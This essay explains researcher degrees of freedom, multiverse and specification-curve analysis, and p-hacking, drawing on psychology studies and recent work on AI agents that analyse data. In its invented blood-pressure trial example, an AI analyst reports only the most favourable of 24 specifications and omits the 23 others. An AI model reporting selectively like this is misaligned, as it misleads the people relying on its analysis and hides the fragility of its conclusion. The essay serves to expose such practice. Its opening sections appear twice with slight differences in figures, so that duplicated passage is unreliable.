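# Researcher degrees of freedom and what many-analysts studies show about AI systems that choose their own analyses

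## The choices an analyst makes between data and conclusion

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices a study leaves to whoever analyses its data, such as which cases to drop, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Each is an analytic choice, or fork, if it has two or more defensible options. Competent people who choose different options can reach different conclusions from identical data. The economist Edward Leamer complained about this in 1983, and psychologists coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. Since then, researchers have measured the problem with many-analysts studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. These studies have found disagreement between teams in several unrelated fields.

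AI systems now make these choices too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents built on language models that read a data set's documentation, write and debug the code, pick the measures and the model, and draft the report. In the experiments of *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents went from variable selection to finished report without human oversight. An automated answerer is an AI system that answers a question and also designs or runs the analysis offered as evidence for its answer.

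In an invented example, a health service wants to know whether reminder phone calls get patients to take their blood-pressure tablets. It has data from a trial of 600 patients, 300 of whom, picked at random, got the calls. It gives the data to an AI, which answers yes and provides a page of explanation and the code. Someone at the health service runs the code and gets the same result.

### What the number means

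The hypothesis is the claim under test, here that calls make patients more likely to take their tablets. The null hypothesis is that the calls make no difference. The estimand is the exact quantity the analyst sets out to estimate, for instance the difference between the share of all the service's blood-pressure patients who would take their tablets with calls and the share who would without them. The estimand takes longer to write out than the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which patients are meant or what counts as taking their tablets.

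The effect size is how big the difference is. In a survey at the end of the trial, 180 of the 300 called patients said they took their tablets, against 150 of the other 300. That is 60% against 50%, an effect of 10 percentage points. Many studies give an odds ratio instead. The odds for called patients are 180 to 120, or 1.5; the odds for the others are 150 to 150, or 1; the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, so 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. (It does not follow that called patients are 50% more likely to take their tablets. Sixty percent is only a fifth more than fifty.)

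The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across new samples of patients analysed in the same way. For these numbers it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 4 percentage points. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point out that the textbook formula for a proportion ignores measurement error, dropout and non-response, so it gives a lower bound at best.

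The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Ten points is about two and a half standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.013. Analysts call a result statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below the significance threshold, which is 0.05 by convention in many fields. A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. With a threshold of 0.05 and no real effect, false positives should occur 5% of the time, but only if the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Otherwise, ordinary choices can push the rate far above 5%.

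### What a rerun checks

A successful rerun shows that this code, applied to these data, gives the stated number. That rules out a copying error or a figure that the AI wrote down without computing it. But the rerun also repeats every choice in the code. It drops the same patients, uses the same survey question and fits the same model, so it returns 0.013 every time.

The only way to find out whether another reasonable analysis would reach the same conclusion is to change the choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) point out that an AI agent's analysis can have standard methods, sensible controls and code that reproduces, and still be an outlier among the analyses that someone could have reported. Methodological review has the same limitation. A reviewer can judge whether the analysis is valid given the path the analyst took, but often cannot see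 whether the analyst took that path because it gave a convenient result.

### Where the forks are

Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, counted 34 kinds of choice between the first idea for a study and its publication, 15 of them in the analysis. Some of these choices have many options. An experiment with three conditions, for example, gives the analyst seven ways to compare, drop or merge the conditions.

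Eight kinds of choices matter most here. Some of the examples come from a 2014 paper which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) went through that paper decision by decision in *Specification Curve*.

1. Exclusions. The hurricane paper left out the two deadliest storms as outliers. Leaving out one, or none, was also reasonable.
2. Measuring the outcome. A psychologist can measure anxiety with a questionnaire or from the heart rate.
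3. Measuring the cause. Two papers in the same psychology journal in 2013 compared women at peak fertility with women at other times. One took peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle, the other as days 7 to 14, and they differed again over which of the remaining days to compare these with.
4. Control variables. One study linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. In its student samples the link went away once age entered the model.
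5. Model. An analyst can fit hurricane deaths with negative binomial regression, which suits counts, or fit the logarithm of deaths with ordinary linear regression.
6. Standard errors. Suppose whole schools, rather than single pupils, get a new textbook. An analyst who treats 600 pupils as 600 independent cases will usually get a smaller standard error than one who allows for pupils in the same school resembling each other.
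7. Threshold. An analyst can set it at 0.05 or at 0.01, and can count differences in both directions or only in the predicted one, which halves the p-value if the result goes the right way.
8. Rule for the verdict. With two outcomes, an analyst can declare the hypothesis supported if either result is significant, or only if both are.

AI analysts make different choices at the same steps. The runs in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* differed in the number of control variables, the regression method and how they calculated standard errors, among other things.

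### One trial, 24 answers

A simplified version of the phone-call example leaves the analyst four choices. The outcome can be what patients said in the survey or whether the pharmacy's records show that they refilled the prescription. The analyst can keep everyone, drop patients who already took their tablets reliably before the trial (they have no room to improve), or drop patients over 80 (carers often manage their tablets). The analysis can use no controls, or control for age and past tablet-taking. The model can pool all patients or give each clinic its own baseline.

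A specification is one complete path, with one option taken at every fork, and it gives one estimate. Here there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 of them. To run every defensible specification and report the whole distribution of results is to do a multiverse analysis, a practice that *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* proposed as a replacement for the single reported analysis. A specification curve is a way to draw the result. The upper panel has one dot per specification, sorted from the smallest estimate to the largest, and the lower panel has a mark under each dot for every option behind it. Turned on its side, with six of the 24 invented results, it looks like this:

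| Rank | Estimate (points) | p-value | Outcome | Patients dropped | Controls | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.80 | refills | over 80 | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
| 12 | 4 | 0.32 | refills | none | none | pooled |
| 13 | 5 | 0.28 | survey | already reliable | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
| 19 | 7 | 0.10 | survey | over 80 | none | pooled |
| 20 | 8 | 0.04 | survey | none | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
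| 24 | 10 | 0.013 | survey | none | none | pooled |

The AI reported estimate number 24. It contains no error, so the health service would not find a problem by rerunning the code. But the report omits the other 23 estimates, 19 of which are not significant at the 0.05 level. All twelve refill estimates sit at the bottom of the curve and all twelve survey estimates at the top, so the conclusion depends on the choice of outcome and hardly at all on the model. Perhaps the calls mostly taught patients what to say in surveys, but a reader who saw only the 10-point result would not think to check.

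The real curve for the hurricane study has 1,728 specifications, which come from five decisions. Estimates of the effect of a feminine name range from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most agree with the original paper's prediction that feminine names lead to more deaths, but very few are statistically significant. Four published critiques had each challenged the paper with an alternative specification. By Simonsohn and colleagues' count, nearly 1,700 specifications could have supported such a critique, and 37 could have supported a defence of the paper.

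Specification curve analysis also tests the curve as a whole. The estimates all come from the same storms, so they are not independent and the analyst cannot simply count the significant ones. Instead, the analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths is due to chance, reruns all 1,728 specifications, and repeats this many times. The analyst then compares the real curve with the shuffled ones.

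One weakness of a multiverse is that multiplying the options can overcount the reasonable analyses. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) work through a case with 36 combinations and warn that options that are fine separately may not be fine together. For example, an analyst might remove outliers aggressively from a small sample and then fit a complicated model to what remains.

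Another temptation is to read shares as probabilities. Five of the 24 specifications are significant, but that doesn't mean the calls have a 21% chance of working. Rohrer and colleagues explain that some specifications are more likely to be right than others, and that all of them use the same data. A share does show where a reported result falls among the alternatives. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, which is the share of defensible analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled for a two-sided test. For the AI's answer, that is 1 in 24, doubled, or about 0.08. This is the lowest m-value possible with 24 specifications, so a cherry-picked result can never look very rare in a small multiverse.

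The objection I would expect a trial statistician to raise first concerns the estimand.

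## The choices an analyst makes between data and conclusion

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices left to whoever analyses a study's data, such as which cases to drop, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Each of these is an analytic choice, or fork, if two or more options are defensible. Competent people who choose different options can reach different conclusions from identical data. The economist Edward Leamer complained about this problem in 1983, and psychologists coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. Researchers have since measured the effect of these choices with many-analysts studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. Teams have disagreed in several unrelated fields.

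AI systems now make these choices too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes how agents built on language models read a data set's documentation, write and debug the code, pick the measures and the model, and draft the report. In the experiments in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents went from variable selection to finished report without human oversight. An automated answerer is an AI system that answers a question and also designs or runs the analysis offered as evidence for its answer.

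In an invented example, a health service wants to know whether reminder phone calls get patients to take their blood-pressure tablets. It has data from a trial in which 300 of 600 patients, picked at random, got the calls. It gives the data to an AI, which answers yes and provides a page of explanation and the code. Someone at the health service runs the code and gets the same result.

### What the number means

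The hypothesis is the claim under test, here that calls make patients more likely to take their tablets. The null hypothesis is that the calls make no difference. The estimand is the exact quantity the analyst sets out to estimate, for instance the difference between the share of all the service's blood-pressure patients who would take their tablets with calls and the share who would without. The estimand takes longer to write out than the hypothesis because "patients" and "take their tablets" can each be defined in many ways.

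The effect size is how big the difference is. In a survey at the end of the trial, 180 of the 300 called patients said they took their tablets, against 150 of the other 300. That is 60% against 50%, an effect of 10 percentage points. Many studies give an odds ratio instead. The odds for called patients are 180 to 120, or 1.5; the odds for the others are 150 to 150, or 1; the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, so 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. (It does not follow that called patients are 50% more likely to take their tablets. Sixty percent is only a fifth more than fifty.)

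The standard error is how much the estimate would vary if someone drew new patients and analysed them in the same way. For these numbers it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 300 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 300, or about 4 percentage points. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point out that the textbook formula for a proportion ignores measurement error, dropout and non-response, so it gives a lower bound at best.

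The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Ten points is about two and a half standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.013. Analysts call a result statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below the significance threshold, which is 0.05 by convention in many fields. A false positive is a significant result where there is no real effect. With a threshold of 0.05 and no real effect, false positives should occur 5% of the time, but only if the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Otherwise, ordinary choices can push the rate far above 5%.

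### What a rerun checks

A successful rerun shows that this code, applied to these data, gives the stated number. That rules out a copying error or a figure that the AI wrote down without computing anything. But the rerun also repeats every choice in the code. It drops the same patients, uses the same survey question and fits the same model, so it returns 0.013 every time.

The only way to find out whether another reasonable analysis would agree is to change the analyst's choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) makes the point about AI agents that an analysis can have standard methods, sensible controls and reproducible code, and still be an outlier among the analyses that someone could have reported. Methodological review can miss this too, because a reviewer can judge whether the analysis is valid given the analyst's choices, but often cannot see whether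 the analyst made those choices because they gave a convenient result.

### Where the forks are

Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, counted 34 kinds of choice that researchers make between the first idea for a study and its publication, 15 of them in the analysis. For some of these choices, the number of options grows quickly. An experiment with only three conditions already gives the analyst seven ways to compare, drop or merge them.

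Eight kinds of choices matter most when an AI system chooses its own analysis. Some of the examples come from a 2014 paper which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) examined that paper's analysis decision by decision.

1. Exclusions. The hurricane paper left out the two deadliest storms as outliers. Leaving out one, or none, was also reasonable.
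2. Measuring the outcome. Wicherts and colleagues give the case of anxiety, which a psychologist can measure with a questionnaire or from the heart rate.
3. Measuring the cause. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, compared two papers on women at peak fertility, both from the same psychology journal in the same year. One took peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle, the other as days 7 to 14, and they differed again over which of the remaining days to use for comparison.
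4. Control variables. One study linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. In its student samples, Gelman and Loken note, the link went away once age entered the model.
5. Model. An analyst can fit hurricane deaths with negative binomial regression, which suits counts, or fit the logarithm of deaths with ordinary linear regression.
6. Standard errors. Suppose whole schools, rather than single pupils, get a new textbook. An analyst who treats 600 pupils as 600 independent cases will usually get a smaller standard error than one who allows for pupils in the same school resembling each other.
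7. Threshold. An analyst can set it at 0.05 or at 0.01, and can count differences in both directions or only in the predicted one, which halves the p-value if the result goes the right way.
8. Rule for the verdict. With two outcomes, an analyst can declare the hypothesis supported if either result is significant, or only if both are.

AI analysts vary in the same choices as human analysts. The runs in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* differed in their number of control variables, regression method and calculation of standard errors, among other things.

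### One trial, 24 answers

Suppose the analyst in the phone-call example has only four choices to make. The outcome can be what patients said in the survey or whether the pharmacy's records show that they refilled the prescription. The analyst can keep everyone, drop patients who already took their tablets reliably before the trial (they have no room to improve), or drop patients over 80 (carers often manage their tablets). The analysis can use no controls or control for age and past tablet-taking. The model can pool all patients or give each clinic its own baseline.

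A specification is one complete path, with one option taken at every fork, and it gives one estimate. Here there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 of them. To run every defensible specification and report the whole distribution of results is to do a multiverse analysis, which *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* proposed in place of the single reported analysis. A specification curve is a way to draw the result. The upper panel has one dot per specification, sorted from the smallest estimate to the largest, and the lower panel has a mark under each dot for every option behind it. Turned on its side, with six of the 24 invented results, it looks like this:

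| Rank | Estimate (points) | p-value | Outcome | Patients dropped | Controls | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.80 | refills | over 80 | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
| 12 | 4 | 0.32 | refills | none | none | pooled |
| 13 | 5 | 0.28 | survey | already reliable | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
| 19 | 7 | 0.10 | survey | over 80 | none | pooled |
| 20 | 8 | 0.04 | survey | none | age, past tablet-taking | by clinic |
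| 24 | 10 | 0.013 | survey | none | none | pooled |

The AI's answer was number 24, and rerunning that analysis would reveal no error. But the report omits the other 23 results, 19 of which miss the 0.05 threshold. All twelve refill estimates are at the bottom of the curve and all twelve survey estimates are at the top, so the conclusion depends mainly on which outcome is used. Perhaps the calls mostly taught patients what to say in surveys, but a reader who saw only the 10-point result would have no reason to check.

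The actual specification curve for the hurricane study covers 1,728 specifications, which come from five analytic decisions. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranges from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates have the sign that the original paper predicted, but only 37 are statistically significant. Four published critiques had each challenged the paper with an alternative specification. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 such critiques and 37 replies defending the paper.

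Specification curve analysis also includes a test of the curve as a whole. The estimates all come from the same storms, so they are not independent, and counting the significant ones is not a valid test. Instead, the analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, so that any remaining link between names and deaths is due to chance. The analyst then reruns all 1,728 specifications, repeats the process many times, and compares the real curve with the curves from the shuffled data.

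Multiverse analysis has weak points, and the phone-call trial has most of them. Multiplying the options together can overcount the reasonable analyses. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) work through a case with 36 combinations and warn that options which are fine separately may not be fine together, such as aggressively removing outliers from a small sample and then fitting a complicated model to it.

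Five of the 24 specifications are significant, but that does not mean the calls have a 21% chance of working. As Rohrer and colleagues explain, some specifications may be more likely to be right than others, and they are not independent of one another. A share does show where a reported result falls among the alternatives. Miao and colleagues use this to define the m-value, which is the share of defensible analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled for a two-sided test. For the AI's answer, that is 1 in 24, doubled, or about 0.08. This is the lowest value possible with 24 specifications, so a small multiverse can't show that a cherry-picked result is very rare.

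A trial statistician would probably object first that the analyses have different estimands. Dropping the patients who were already reliable changes the question from the effect on everyone to the effect on people with room to improve, and the answers can differ without anyone having chosen arbitrarily. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one very large multiverse in which many of the models were no longer justified once the critic fixed a single estimand, and those models had produced a lot of the spread. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn whether the calls work. It matters much less for learning what an analyst could have reported, since the health service asked a loose question and the AI got to pick the estimand as well.

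### Fishing, forking and honest disagreement

The health service may now know that its AI reported the largest of 24 estimates. It still doesn't know how that happened.

The AI may have run all 24 and reported the one with the smallest p-value. That would be open p-hacking. *Big little lies* uses "p-hacking" for anything a researcher does to make a non-significant p-value significant. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes an everyday laboratory version, in which a researcher gathers a bit more data, removes a few outliers, switches to logarithms, redefines the outcome, and stops at significance or when the money runs out.

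The AI may also have run only one analysis, but chosen it after looking at the data. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths and distinguish it from fishing. Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices and T the test. An analyst who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). An analyst who fishes computes T for many different φ and reports the best result. In the forking-paths case, which lies between these two, the analyst computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), with choices that depend on the data. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Because the researcher tests only the pattern that appears, they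 can truthfully deny having fished.

Gelman and Loken argue that a published paper can fairly be criticised for what its authors would have done with other data, because a p-value already depends on data that were not observed. It is the chance of a result at least as large as the one found, across all the data sets that could have come up if there were no real effect. If the analysis would have changed with the data, the calculation is wrong.

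Analysts can honestly disagree even if neither tries several analyses or looks at the data before choosing one. Two analysts can write down their plans before the trial starts, one trusting surveys and the other trusting pharmacy records, and get results of 10 points and 4 points. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest comparing the sets of specifications that each analyst considers reasonable. If the sets are nearly the same but the reported results differ, the difference comes from which few results each analyst reported. If the sets barely overlap, the analysts disagree about theory or method and should debate that. Preregistration, a public plan written before the data arrive, can stop p-hacking and data-guided choices if it is specific enough, but it doesn't resolve honest disagreement, because a preregistered analysis is still one path out of 24.

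An AI agent's final report looks the same in all three cases. Its log, if someone keeps one, lists every specification it ran, so it exposes open p-hacking that a human team might not remember. Data-guided choices are harder to detect because they depend on what the agent would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken could only argue about what human researchers would have done, but an investigator can rerun an agent on shuffled data and see what it does. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* presents this kind of controlled experiment on the analysis process as something that studies of human teams cannot provide.

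## Psychology experiments in which ordinary choices produce false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reported an experiment in which listening to a Beatles song appeared to make people younger. They randomly assigned twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to hear either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", an instrumental. The students then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040).

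A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so this result is certainly a false positive. Such certainty is unusual. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that it was hard to come up with an obviously false hypothesis in a field where people were willing to believe a lot of things. The participants were real, the statistical test was standard, and everything in the write-up was true.

Later in the same paper they reported what they had left out. They had tested 34 students and played some of them a third song, "Hot Potato" by the children's group The Wiggles. They checked for significance after every ten or so students, with no rule for when to stop. They also asked for the students' father's age, mother's age, how old they felt, their politics, the square root of 100, whether computers are complicated machines, and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award, among other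 things. Any of these could have served as a control variable, and they used father's age. Without it, the age gap shrinks from 1.4 years to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.33.

Someone who had the data and code behind the short version would have reproduced the p-value of 0.040. Simmons and colleagues rejected compulsory data posting as a remedy, partly because checking the data is too much work for readers, and partly because a journal that lets authors drop "Hot Potato" from the article would presumably let them drop it from the posted data too. They instead proposed disclosure requirements, under which authors would fix the stopping rule in advance, list every variable and condition, report results with and without any excluded cases and control variables, and collect at least 20 participants per condition.

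Researchers adopted some of these rules more than others. Simmons and colleagues looked at 44 empirical articles in three leading journals that cited the paper. Of these, 23 cited it for the disclosure rules, and only four of those said they had disclosed everything, though others may have done so without saying it. The rule cited most often was the 20-participant rule, which Simmons and colleagues by then considered the least important, with a threshold that was "comically low".

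### Four choices and a 61% error rate

The song experiment combined several choices, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Simmons and colleagues measured that by computer simulation. They generated 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed, let an imaginary researcher use some flexibility on each sample, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. The starting point was an experiment with two conditions and 20 participants in each. They gave the researcher four kinds of freedom:

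- Two outcomes, correlated at 0.5. The researcher tests each one and also their average.
- More participants. The researcher tests after 20 per condition, and if the result is not significant, adds 10 per condition and tests again.
- A covariate, which is another name for a control variable. Here it is gender, assigned by the computer at random. The researcher tests without it, with it, and with an interaction, meaning that the treatment may work differently for men and women.
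- A condition to drop. The experiment has three conditions, and the researcher compares each pair and also tests for a trend across all three.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives at 0.05 | False positives at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| Two outcomes | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding participants | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Covariate | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Dropping a condition | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcomes + participants | 14.4% | 3.3% |
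| Outcomes + participants + covariate | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

None of the four freedoms alone pushes the false-positive rate past 13%, which is bad but perhaps tolerable. Together they give a researcher better than even odds of a significant result when no real effect exists. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 helps less than it might appear to. With all four freedoms, 21.5% of samples still pass, about 21 times the nominal rate, compared with 12 times at 0.05.

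The choice in the participants row is probably the one researchers would defend. Simmons et al. found that many of their colleagues thought peeking at the data and then collecting more had a trivial effect on the false-positive rate. In a separate simulation, a researcher who started with 10 participants per condition, tested after each further participant per condition and gave up at 50 got a false positive 22% of the time. Testing only after every 20 extra participants still produced a false positive 12.7% of the time.

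They also looked at how researchers decide which responses to exclude, a choice the simulation did not include. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times from one journal, the cut-off for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Other articles excluded the slowest 2.5% or 10%, or set the cut-off between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations above the mean. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the wanted result.

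### Why the rate rises, and why it rises less than it could

If there is no effect, a single test at the 0.05 threshold has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k independent tests all find nothing with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever is left over:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

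When no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive across independent tests at the 5% significance level is 5% for one test, 23% for 5, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. It passes 50% at the 14th test. In *Big little lies*, Angelika Stefan and Felix Schönbrodt (2023) simulated a researcher who tests ten uncorrelated outcomes and reports any that are significant. The false-positive rate rose to roughly 40%, as calculated above.

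Few real analyses are independent, though. An analyst who changes the control variables or drops two outliers still uses nearly all the same data. If chance produced no pattern in the first analysis, it probably produced none in the second, so the second adds less risk of a false positive. Testing a second outcome adds no risk if it is perfectly correlated with the first, and as much as an independent test would if the two are uncorrelated.

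The first freedom in the table involves three tests. Its simulated false positive rate was 9.5%, between the 5% expected from one test and the 14.3% the formula gives for three independent tests. With all four freedoms, the researcher can run 72 analyses by combining three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons. Seventy-two independent tests would produce at least one false positive 97.5% of the time. The simulation gave 60.7%, about the rate for 18 independent tests.

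Some choices barely raise the false-positive rate because the alternative analyses are so similar. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated a researcher who could switch between seven versions of a test for comparing two groups, all on the same data. The false-positive rate was about 7.5%, compared with 30% for seven independent tests. They also found that comparing several treatment groups with one shared control group inflates the rate less than swapping in a new predictor does, because half of the data stays the same across comparisons.

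So the risk of a false positive can't be estimated well from the number of specifications without knowing how similar they are. For the 24 specifications of the phone-call trial, the formula gives 71%, but that is an upper limit because all 24 use the same 600 patients and the two outcomes probably overlap a good deal.

### One test is enough

The simulated researcher runs several analyses and hides most of them. Gelman and Loken describe a researcher who runs only one analysis but would have run a different one on different data, a problem they call the garden of forking paths. This alone can push the false-positive rate above 5%.

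Suppose a researcher surveys two equally large groups of women, students and non-students, plots the data, sees which group shows the bigger difference, and tests only that group. The researcher runs only one test, but it comes out significant exactly when at least one of the two possible tests would have, so its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Running both tests and reporting the more significant one would give the same rate.

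One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a 2013 paper by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women at other points in their cycle. Beall and Tracy had their hypothesis before they had the data, but their theory concerned reddish shades in general. They combined red and pink, and the theory would equally have allowed a result for red alone or pink alone. They found the pattern in both a sample of students and a sample of adults recruited online, but they could easily have explained a pattern in only one of them by age. Their rules for whom to include were also loose. In the second sample, 9 of the 24 women did not meet the paper's own criterion about days since their last period, and the first sample, supposedly of women under 40, included women aged up to 47.

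Tracy and Beall replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis that followed from earlier work, and had not fished for results. Gelman and Loken accept that they did not fish, but argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that only the scientific one was fixed in advance. Gelman (2014) returned to the dispute on his blog, again arguing that a single analysis can have a multiple comparisons problem.

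The argument is open to attack because no one can observe what a researcher would have done with other data. The researcher can insist that the analysis would have been the same. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, because such a researcher could have preregistered the plan and because papers on the same topic in the same subfield use different rules. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different paper and says that a paper should report what the data contain. They object only that the p-value then no longer has its intended meaning.

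Gelman and Loken say that the evidence for Beall and Tracy's hypothesis is weaker than it looks, but they do not conclude that the hypothesis is false. They say that the choice of analysis matters most when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. With a large, precisely measured effect, nearly every analysis leads to the same answer.

### One fertility study, analysed up to 210 ways

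Anyone with a study's data can run the other possible analyses, although nobody can observe the choices that the research team would have made. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced this approach, called multiverse analysis, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and applied it to a paper by Kristina Durante, Ashley Rae and Vladas Griskevicius. The paper reported that, near ovulation, single women were less religious and leaned towards Barack Obama, while women in relationships were more religious and leaned towards Mitt Romney. The first study had 275 women and the second had 502.

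Steegen et al. kept the original paper's statistical tests and varied only the five steps that turn raw answers into a data set.

1. Which days count as high and low fertility. They used five definitions. In the original, days 7 to 14 are high and days 17 to 25 are low; in another, days 9 to 17 are high and every other day is low.
2. How to estimate when a woman's next period starts, which determines her cycle day. There are three ways, one of which was only possible in the second study.
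3. Who counts as single. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner", which fits both groups. An analyst can count these women as single, count them as being in a relationship, or leave them out.
4. Whether to drop women whose cycles fall outside 25 to 35 days, using either the length they reported or the length computed from their dates, or to keep everyone.
5. Whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates.

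For the first study this makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and for the second 270. Some combinations are inconsistent, for instance those that exclude women based on their reported cycle length but use computed cycle length to estimate where they are in their cycle. After removing 60 inconsistent combinations from each study, Steegen et al. had 120 data sets for the first study and 210 for the second. Where possible, they took the alternatives from earlier work by Durante and her collaborators, so the original team would find it hard to call them unreasonable.

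| Outcome | Published p-value | Data sets | Share with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

The finding in the first row holds up worst. It is significant in only 7 of 120 data sets, including the one used in the published analysis, and the p-values in the others are spread over the whole range from 0.05 to 1. The other four significant findings hold up in about half of the data sets. Steegen et al. think we should reserve judgement on those, since a good reason to prefer one option could still settle the matter.

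Sometimes a single choice decides the result. For social attitudes, the effect is significant in nearly every data set that counts women in the ambiguous dating category as single, and not significant when they count as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have made this choice unnecessary and left 40 and 70 data sets instead of 120 and 210. Voting and donations show no such pattern, and any of the five choices can change whether the result is significant.

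These numbers understate researchers' freedom in one respect, because the multiverse holds the statistical model fixed, and allowing different models would multiply the possible analyses. The shares of significant results only measure how fragile a finding is. Steegen et al. state that a multiverse analysis does not test for selective reporting. A team could land on one of the 7 significant data sets with its first and only attempt.

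### How often it happens

The 61% figure is the false-positive rate for a researcher who studies a nonexistent effect and uses all four freedoms every time. It doesn't measure how many researchers do this, though people have often read it as if it did. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many articles about psychological research have quoted the 2011 paper to suggest a high rate of false positives in the literature.

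That rate depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, which a simulation cannot establish. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, detect 80% of the real effects, and get a false positive 61% of the time when there is no effect. If half the hypotheses are true, 43% of the significant results are false. If 900 are true, the figure is 8%. If half are true but everyone sticks to one planned analysis, it is 6%. I think this objection is correct, and it limits what the 2011 simulations can show about psychology as a whole. They are still useful for judging a single result whose analyst had all these options.

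In a survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, cited by Stefan and Schönbrodt, more than 60% of psychologists admitted to reporting only some of their outcome measures, 38% to deciding on exclusions after seeing how they affected the results, and 22% to rounding down p-values. Such admission rates are hard to interpret, however. For stopping data collection on the basis of interim results, Simmons and colleagues cite about 70% from an early manuscript of the survey, while Stefan and Schönbrodt cite 15.6% from the published version, presumably because the questions were worded differently. Others can check for rounding, and in one set of 2,470 p-values reported as exactly 0.05, about two thirds were actually larger.

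Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined published papers for *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* and concluded that p-hacking is widespread across the sciences, but that its effect seems weak relative to the real effects under study. They expect that it does not drastically alter the consensus from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. This is reassuring about whole literatures, but less so for someone with one report from one analyst and nothing to pool it with. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that no existing method can detect p-hacking from a single study's p-value.

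Their own simulations don't settle how common p-hacking is either, and they say so. What they add is breadth. They took 12 p-hacking strategies from the literature, where Simmons and colleagues had simulated four, and tried each at several strengths on samples of 30 to 300. Some of the results:

| Strategy | Version simulated | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among outcomes | ten uncorrelated outcomes | about 40% |
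| Excluding outliers | 12 detection methods | almost 30% |
| Transforming variables | logarithm, reciprocal, square root | over 25% |
| Testing subgroups | one two-way split, such as men and women | just above 10% |
| Cutting a continuous variable into groups | four ways of treating it | about 10% |
| Rounding down | accepts anything below 0.051 | 5.1% |

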